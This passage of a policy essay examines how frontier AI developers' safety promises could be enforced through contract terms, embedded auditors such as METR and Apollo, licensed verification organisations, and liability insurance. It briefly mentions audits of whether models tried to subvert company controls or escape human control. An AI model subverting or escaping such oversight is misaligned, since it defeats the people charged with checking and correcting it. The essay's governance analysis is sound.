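Amendments can do the same. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first read a rule on the day it replaces the old one. An amendment lock prevents this by delaying any weakening of a promise or by requiring an outsider's consent to it. For instance, if a weaker rule took effect only after six months and did not apply to models already in training, a company could not rewrite a rule just as it starts to constrain the company. The company should stay free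 to tighten the promise at any time.

### Which of Anthropic's clauses an outsider could prove broken

The clauses of version 3.0 vary widely in how much an outsider would need to know.

| Clause | What an outsider would have to prove | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | The dates of two reports | Yes, from public records |
| Publish each policy change by the day it takes effect | The date of publication | Yes, from public records |
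| Send a report to the outside reviewer within a week of sending it to the board, when a review is due | Two dates | Yes, with company records |
| Keep filters at least as robust as the first "Constitutional Classifiers", which block requests for help with weapons | How both sets of filters hold up under attack | Yes, with a skilled tester |
| When clearly in the lead, require a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained | That the argument is weak and that no rival is close | Only with a judge and facts about rivals |
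| When all close competitors have strong safety measures, match them or delay | How safe every competitor is | Only with a judge and facts about rivals |
| Make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it costs no more | Both companies' costs, and how hard Anthropic tried | Only with a judge and facts about rivals |

Breaches are easiest to prove for clauses about publishing and paperwork, and hardest for clauses that could keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic writes in Appendix A, which contains the last three clauses, that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The duty to match competitors also doesn't apply if even one of them is careless. A drafter could make a breach of such a clause provable by naming the competitors and the certificate each must hold, though somebody would first have to issue the certificates.

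### Fixed tests and expert judgment

A test score is about the easiest trigger to prove, since both sides can read the number. Anthropic began with tests that it specified in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

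The Carnegie primer explains why a good fixed test is hard to find. The ideal test would give novices basic equipment and the model and see whether they could build a biological weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute come close but are slow and expensive. Most tests are therefore sets of questions, and answering them is much easier than making a weapon. It is reassuring when a model fails such a test, but a pass leaves it largely unclear whether the model could help a novice build a weapon, as Anthropic found.

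Scores can also mislead. A model may score well because it has memorised similar questions, or badly because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it no tools. A developer that doesn't want its model to cross a threshold has little reason to test it thoroughly, so an outsider should run the test or at least watch it.

A contract can combine a fixed test with expert judgment by matching the consequence to the quality of the test. The result of a crude set of questions is weak grounds for banning a model for a year, but it is enough to justify letting experts examine the model for a month before they make the judgment.

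### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its long-standing investor and cloud supplier, applied both methods to one very vague trigger. Some of Microsoft's rights were to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the companies reportedly agreed in 2023 on a financial test, which required OpenAI's systems to be able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Accountants could at least begin to assess whether that test had been met, though profit has little to do with intelligence.

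In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. So a frontier developer has already agreed to let outside experts decide a hard technical question with a great deal of money at stake.

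But the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That suited Microsoft, which stood to lose if OpenAI declared it too early. Under a safety promise, however, a developer gains by declaring a dangerous capability late or never. A safety panel would therefore need the power to take up the question on its own initiative or at an outsider's request.

The panel also lost its main purpose within six months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and so does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The announcement mentions neither the panel nor the rights to research methods, so the panel may keep some minor role. Two parties can generally drop a term if they both want to, so a safety promise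 between a developer and a friendly investor would be easy to remove unless someone else also had to consent.

### Mentioning a rule and promising to follow it

In OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the customer made promises that the developer wanted to be able to enforce. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main wording, which allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", within certain limits. The wording also states that, under a directive of January 2023, AI in autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later change.

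Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this contract does not hold the department to the current directive. They read the sentence about the directive as describing an existing rule without committing the department to follow it. On their reading, if the department rewrites the directive, the contract won't keep the old version in force. Another sentence stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. Parties who want today's law to keep applying to their contract normally include a "freezing clause", and the published wording has none.

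OpenAI can point out that the citation carries a date, that the word "must" could express a duty, and that unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer. But a well-drafted term would not need these arguments. The parties could have copied the 2023 testing rules into an annex and written that the department "will follow Annex A, whatever its policies later provide". Howard and Versweyveld doubt that courts would hold the government to a clause freezing the law, but a private developer has no such sovereign power to invoke. It can commit itself to today's version of its safety framework, copied out in full, and remain bound after it publishes a weaker one.

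On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an addition that bars the department, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, finds two weak points in the wording. The first phrase leaves the government to interpret the limit, and "intentionally" may allow surveillance that is a by-product of another task. Any remedy might also come months or years after a breach. She thinks OpenAI's technical controls may protect better than the wording, because they could block a forbidden use as it happens.

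It then became unclear which text the parties had signed. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the surveillance wording in early March, the parties had agreed on it but not formally signed it. The Intercept later sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. According to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The parties to a safety promise can easily avoid this confusion by giving the decider a complete signed copy on the first day.

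### The sample promise

The promise below is invented, as are its numbers. A developer makes it in a contract with an enforcer, such as an insurer or a lender:

> The Developer will not release a Covered Model to any customer until the Tester has had 30 days' full access to that model and has published its report.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A Covered Model is one that correctly answers at least 60 of 100 unpublished questions about laboratory biology. The Tester, an outside organisation that the contract names, writes the questions and runs the test. Any model that the Developer has not submitted counts as covered. |
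| Duty | Nobody except the Developer's staff and the Tester may use the model. Free trials and previews count as releases. |
| Deadline | The 30 days start when the Tester confirms in writing that its access works, and days without access don't count. The Tester then has 15 days to publish. If it misses that date, the Decider appoints a replacement. |
| Evidence | The Developer hands over its access logs and a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if the weights do. It does so before testing and again within five working days of release. Missing records are a breach. |
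| Decider | The parties appoint an arbitrator and a technical adviser for five years and pay them in advance. The enforcer, the Tester or the Developer can ask for a ruling, which is due in 14 days. |
| Exceptions | A court or government order compels the release, or the Tester certifies that an update to a model already on sale adds no significant capability. The Developer must prove the exception. |
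| Amendments | The Developer may tighten the promise alone. To weaken it, the Developer needs the consent of the enforcer and of an independent trustee who also signs the contract, and must then wait 180 days. Models already in training stay under the old terms. The Tester may replace the questions if the new set still catches every model that the old set caught. |

The trigger is deliberately crude. Anthropic's models already passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so this test would probably flag nearly every new flagship model but not smaller ones. A false alarm would delay the developer by about six weeks, or less if its own testing ran at the same time.

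The promise does not cover use inside the company, although several of the 2026 incidents began in test environments. Outsiders can see a customer release, but they would need much deeper access to the company's records to check a promise about internal use.

The report also does not have to be favourable, so the developer could release a model the day after the Tester called it dangerous. This is a real weakness. Giving the Tester a veto would protect the public better, but the parties would then fight over whether the Tester was right, and a developer would be much less likely to sign. With the current wording, most disputes can be settled by checking dates. Suppose the Tester's access runs from 1 to 30 March, customers get the model on 10 April, and the Tester publishes on 14 April. The developer has broken its promise by releasing the model four days before the report, even if the report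 is favourable.

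## Giving enforcement power to auditors

The Tester in the sample promise is a simple kind of auditor that runs one test, spends 30 days with the model and publishes a report. Auditors of frontier developers can do much more, and since autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have let some of them see a surprising amount. But the companies have given them very little power to act on what they see.

### What an auditor does

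GovAI's *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025. Compliance is much easier to enforce because the company has already written down the standard, though a company can easily meet a weak one.

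Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors both to verify what a company claims about safety and security and to measure its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm internally before any customer uses it.

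Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to adequacy reviews, where an auditor may be able to offer little more than an informed opinion. It matters less for a promise like the sample one, which depends on a test score and some dates.

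### What an auditor needs to see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, and nobody can learn about those procedures from the model alone.

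Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's internals, the training process, staff, governance records, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. To limit leaks, the company could show the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, and only on company premises.

This kind of access can change an auditor's mind. When METR reviewed the part about misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its staff read the private version. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), reports that the private version contained real examples of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

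Anthropic has since gone further and brought in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company much as employees do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-person METR team had started work on these terms. The team has company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of its models' architecture, because the evaluators also work with its rivals and might accidentally disclose something.

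*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes narrower agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months on four claims, one of which is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use. Mowshowitz likes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic on employee-level access. Apollo's format has one advantage for an enforcer, which is that it produces a finding on each claim, and it is easier to attach a contractual consequence to a finding than to a general impression.

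### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. AAL-1, which they recommend as a starting point for all frontier AI, matches the best practice of early 2026, in which auditors mostly examine a particular system and depend heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess risk across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 auditors assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

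A company that has broken an expensive promise has a reason to deceive the auditor, and with present methods a determined developer might show the auditor one model and release another. The contract has to partly make up for this weakness. It can make a false statement to the auditor a separate breach, and it can require the digital fingerprint described in the sample promise, which is used to check that the released model is the one the auditor tested.

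Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, as the company updates the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. A lender or insurer could then tell in June whether a report from March is still valid.

### Six questions for the contract

The GovAI paper on compliance reviews lists six practical questions and gives "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" answers to each. The table below gives the answers that would suit an enforceable promise like the sample one, and these answers are not GovAI's.

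| GovAI's question | An answer that suits enforcement |
|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | An organisation that the contract names, with a named replacement |
| What information can it use? | A list of records, plus interviews and anything else it reasonably requests |
| How does it assess compliance? | Clause by clause, finding each one kept, broken or impossible to judge |
| What do outsiders learn? | The finding on every clause, even if the company redacts the evidence |
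| How do the findings affect development and deployment? | The company cannot release the model before the report is out |
| When do reviews take place? | Before each covered release, and on a fixed date every year |

Reviews also have drawbacks. GovAI's *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists security risks, expense and damage to the company's reputation. A company will want to limit the reputational damage, but an enforcer relies on it, so the two will probably argue most about what outsiders learn.

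### Five remedies, from weakest to strongest

At a minimum, an auditor needs the right to publish without the company's approval. METR now has this right at Anthropic, with an important exception for redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within certain categories, and that Anthropic decides what falls within them. Before these terms, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or cut any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic cut nothing, even though METR had concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and not because Anthropic's safeguards worked.

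Redaction mattered more in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders who want to act on the assessment have to take METR's word for much of it. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can independently establish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

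A qualified opinion goes a step further, with the auditor formally vouching for everything except a stated problem. Financial auditors issue such opinions about company accounts, and companies dread them because lenders often insist on a clean one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was much like a qualified opinion. It agreed overall that the catastrophic risk was low, but raised doubts about Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR may also state whether its findings depend on redacted material. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced any loan, licence or contract that depends on a clean opinion from its evaluators.

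An auditor that loses confidence in a client can also resign and give its reasons. When an auditor leaves an American public company, the company must disclose the change and ask the auditor to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. The announced terms for AI evaluators contain no such procedure, although METR may describe the access it actually received. In a pilot in early 2026, METR instead gave the participating companies a "silent exit option". METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the companies influenced this choice. A contract could require the auditor to publish a letter whenever it leaves, whatever the reason, so that nobody could treat the letter itself as an accusation or conceal a dispute by saying nothing.

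The next remedy is notice to a regulator, an insurer or another party that can penalise the developer. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announced terms provide for it. Under the White House Accord, the auditors due by the end of December report only to the company's board committee. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its Accord commitments, so its Accord auditors may be the same four organisations. A private contract can add this remedy in one sentence that requires the auditor to send its report to the enforcer and the developer at the same time.

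The strongest remedy is to bar the company from releasing the model without a certificate. No current arrangement does this, and neither does the sample promise. In a more limited version, the Tester could certify only that it had its 30 days of access, that the report has been published and that the fingerprints match. The Tester is very unlikely to be wrong about these facts, so a developer would have less to fear from letting it withhold the certificate.

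The power to decide whether a model is certified as safe would be much greater, and riskier for the auditor. If an auditor wrongly withholds a certificate and the delayed release costs the developer $400 million, the developer may sue. A small nonprofit that fears such a lawsuit may certify a model when it shouldn't. Auditors with this power would need protection from claims over honest mistakes, and developers would need a quick appeal to the decider.

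### When the audited company chooses and pays

A developer that picks its own auditor can reward a lenient one with more work. Desai (2026) observes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore assess controls it had helped design. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would probably profit from stricter rules.

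Anthropic has set itself a stricter standard, under which its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is too big to depend on one client, but the two have a close business relationship. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government to pay for evaluations, and it is discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofits in which the nonprofits would use their own funds. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

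OpenAI's choice of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, raises a different problem. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that company. However, Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire may be more of a contractor than an auditor.

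Refusing payment does not remove an auditor's conflict of interest. According to METR's website, AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure model use. METR also cannot do its work without their cooperation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

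METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it. But however honest METR's staff are, Anthropic can still revoke their access. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but banks cannot dismiss those examiners.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the audited company pays the auditor comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system and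 left the rest under the old one.

The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent teams made back-checks, which means that they returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
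- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from better auditors.

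Plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, a modest but real improvement (the standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary from plant to plant). The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment could not measure the effect of each one separately.

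### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too. Measuring soot is far simpler than judging whether an AI model is safe, and auditors still got it badly wrong when the plant was paying them. AI auditors may be more tempted to misreport, because an auditor who slants a judgment about alignment is much less likely to be caught than one who invents a soot reading.

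The remedy is harder to copy because AI has only a handful of frontier developers and not many more organisations that can assess them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a good supply of auditors. Sending an auditor to a randomly chosen developer each year would also spread trade secrets around the industry. Back-checks need something that two people can measure independently, and much of what people worry about with AI has no agreed measure. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish plants, and without that power more truthful reports might have changed very little.

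A private contract could still include some of the package. For the sample promise, the parties could name four qualified organisations and draw the Tester by lot for each model. The developer could pay five years of fees in advance into an account it doesn't control. A second organisation could rerun the 100 biology questions on one model in five, chosen at random. Because the score is a number, a large discrepancy would be hard to explain away. If the contract barred a Tester that failed such a check, and this cost it $10 million in future fees, shading a result would carry an expected loss of $2 million. That is enough to outweigh a small favour from the developer but perhaps not a large one.

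### Independent verification organizations

Several American legislators want to give auditors legal status as independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit or certify AI developers. The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

The bill has two tiers of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

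"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is so loose that two honest IVOs could easily disagree when weighing, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

The IVO would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on whether that response was enough. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It could also refer violations to the Attorney General. The Secretary, not the IVO, could block a model, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with orders of up to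 90 days that the Secretary could renew.

A developer that broke its own framework, or refused to retain an IVO or give it access, could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting six weeks would bring a fine of at most $42 million, which would not deter a company that stood to gain the $400 million in the earlier example. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $10 million a day, or $420 million over six weeks, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill sets no specific fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendations, but it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

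Developers would still choose and pay their IVOs. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill provides for rules on independence and funding. An IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Commerce Department could also order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, similar to Gujarat's back-checks. But the bill does not include Gujarat's other main reforms, random assignment and central payment of auditors, and it does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with another licensed one.

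People harmed by a model could rarely sue the IVO that had approved it. The bill makes IVOs immune unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Auditors may need immunity to take on work where one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves the risk of losing their licences as the main pressure on them to be careful. With only a few IVOs in business, the government might hesitate to revoke a licence.

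LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill reached the House on 23 July and went to two committees, where it remained in early September. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill would create a single national standard. It would therefore bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, which might displace parts of California's SB 53.

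State legislators have tried offering rewards instead. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits for harm if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot scheme in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it.

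If an IVO refused such a certificate, the company would lose legal protection, which would give the auditor some power even though it couldn't stop a release. That power also makes the payer conflict more serious, because the more a certificate is worth, the harder a developer will look for an IVO that grants one easily. The AI Frontiers essay argues for compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

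### Auditors against the five tests

| Test | Embedded evaluators now | Auditors due under the Accord | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect a breach | Often, within the access the company grants | Depends on the scope the company agrees | Usually, with a legal right to records and staff |
| Has the right to act | Can publish, subject to redactions | Can only report to the board committee | Can report to officials and refer violations |
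| Has reason to act | Yes, but needs the company's goodwill | Weak if it wants the next contract | Mixed, since the developer pays but the state can revoke the licence |
| Can impose a large enough cost | No, only embarrassment | No | Not by itself, but officials can fine or suspend |
| Cannot be removed | Fails | Fails | Fails, since the developer can switch IVOs |

Auditors are strongest at detecting violations, which is also the ability other enforcers most lack. A lender or an insurer is unlikely to find out on its own whether a developer tested the right model for 30 days.

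The parties to a contract can fix the problem in the last row fairly easily by appointing the auditor for five years, paying it in advance and letting the developer dismiss it only with the enforcer's consent. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions, and job security doesn't give them that influence. Someone who can withhold money or supplies from the developer has to agree beforehand to act on the auditor's report.

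## Giving enforcement power to insurers

Liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder has harmed, up to a limit stated in the policy. An insurer that covers a frontier developer loses money when the developer is careless and somebody sues, so it has its own reasons to read an auditor's report. It can protect itself by writing safety conditions into the policy. So far, developers have little need for the cover, and few insurers want to sell it.

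### How a policy can enforce a promise

An insurer has the most influence before the policy starts, when it can inspect the company and refuse to cover it. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that offers a safety standard, audits and insurance for AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AIUC makes certification against its standard a condition of cover and that outside evaluators check each customer every quarter. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, funded the study. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover a developer until the developer had signed the sample promise and hired the Tester.

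The insurer can then adjust the premium according to the developer's safeguards. Most commercial liability policies run for a year, but the insurer can reassess the premium sooner if the risk changes. The AI Frontiers essay on compulsory insurance suggests reassessing it when a developer starts a new frontier training run, publishes a model's weights, or finds capabilities beyond those already evaluated.

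A warranty is a promise by the policyholder that, if broken, frees the insurer from paying. For the sample promise, the warranty could say that the insurer won't pay for harm caused by a Covered Model released before the Tester's report. The developer that released its model on 10 April, four days before the report, would have had no cover for that model. The insurer needs to know only whether the developer waited, not how much the test reduces the risk. But insurers often discover a breach only when they investigate a claim, after the harm. Refusing to pay can also hurt the victims more than the developer. To avoid this, the policy could require the insurer to pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, much as a guarantor does under a surety bond.

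An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy. If a policy excludes all harm involving AI, the developer gains nothing under that policy by being careful. The insurer can also end the cover by cancelling the policy, and can do so before anyone is hurt. For the sample promise, the policy could let the insurer cancel at short notice once the Decider finds a breach.

Losing insurance can stop a company from doing business if others require it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the ships could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. AI developers face a milder version of this pressure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses.

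### When skipping the safeguard still pays

Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover and any claim uses up the whole amount. The insurer adds 50% to its expected claims to allow for expenses, profit and uncertainty. All the figures are invented.

| | With the 30-day test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim in a year | 2% | 4% |
| Expected claims | $10 million | $20 million |
| Premium | $15 million | $30 million |

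The test saves the developer $15 million a year in premiums. If skipping it lets the developer release a model earlier and earn $400 million, the developer will skip it and pay the higher premium.

More cover would make the saving larger. Write *L* for the policy limit, *d* for the reduction in the chance of a claim, and *m* for the insurer's markup. The premium saving is

(1 + *m*) × *d* × *L*.

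With the same markup and the same reduction in risk, the saving reaches $400 million only when the limit is about $13.3 billion.

A warranty alone wouldn't change the developer's decision either. A developer that skipped the test and lost its cover would take on $20 million in expected claims, still far less than the $400 million it would gain by skipping. But if its customers refused to buy from an uninsured supplier, and it lost $50 million a day in profit as a result, eight days without cover would cancel the gain.

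Real premium discounts have had similarly weak effects on computer security. Woods and Moore (2019), in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, found that most security measures cost far more than they save in premiums. A discount may persuade a company that was already close to adopting a measure, but it mostly rewards companies for measures they already had.

### Cover in 2025 and 2026

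Many business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call any AI coverage under these policies "silent cover", and the parties may have to go to court to find out whether it exists. AIUC and its co-authors estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

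Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity, mostly by preparing to exclude AI. More than 60 have filed AI exclusions with state regulators, who had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has secured the option but says it has no current plans to use it.

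A small specialist market covers AI explicitly. Munich Re has offered insurance since 2018 that pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as false chatbot answers, and AIUC covers up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the economy's dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, but one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

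Frontier developers can buy larger policies, but these are still small for companies of their size. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. With that limit, the test in the example would save only $9 million in premiums. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Trout is almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions would rule out cover for several of the disasters that worry governments most.

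OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent company. A captive can help a developer set money aside for claims, but it is useless as an outside enforcer because the developer owns it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is a 2026 report by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to GovAI's summary, it forecasts that the industry could offer insurance policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits in the billions, by 2030 if it coordinates. Several of the organisations behind the report would profit from such a market, so the forecast may be optimistic.

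### The case for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in an AI Frontiers essay, republished by the institute, that the law should make frontier developers buy liability insurance. His main argument is that an insurer has its own capital at stake, so a lenient insurer, unlike a lenient auditor, has to pay the resulting claims. An insurer also has reason to price the risk accurately, because it loses money if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. Since its money stays at risk throughout the policy, it has reason to keep monitoring the developer after the first inspection.

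The insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, but those experts would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which now tests consumer products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned and wanted honest assessments of the dangers of electricity.

Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which requires much less technical knowledge than judging models. Developers would get no legal immunity in return. Requiring cover would also create demand that is now missing, because a company has little reason to insure against damages too large for it to pay. Cancellation would become a serious threat if a developer could not legally operate without cover.

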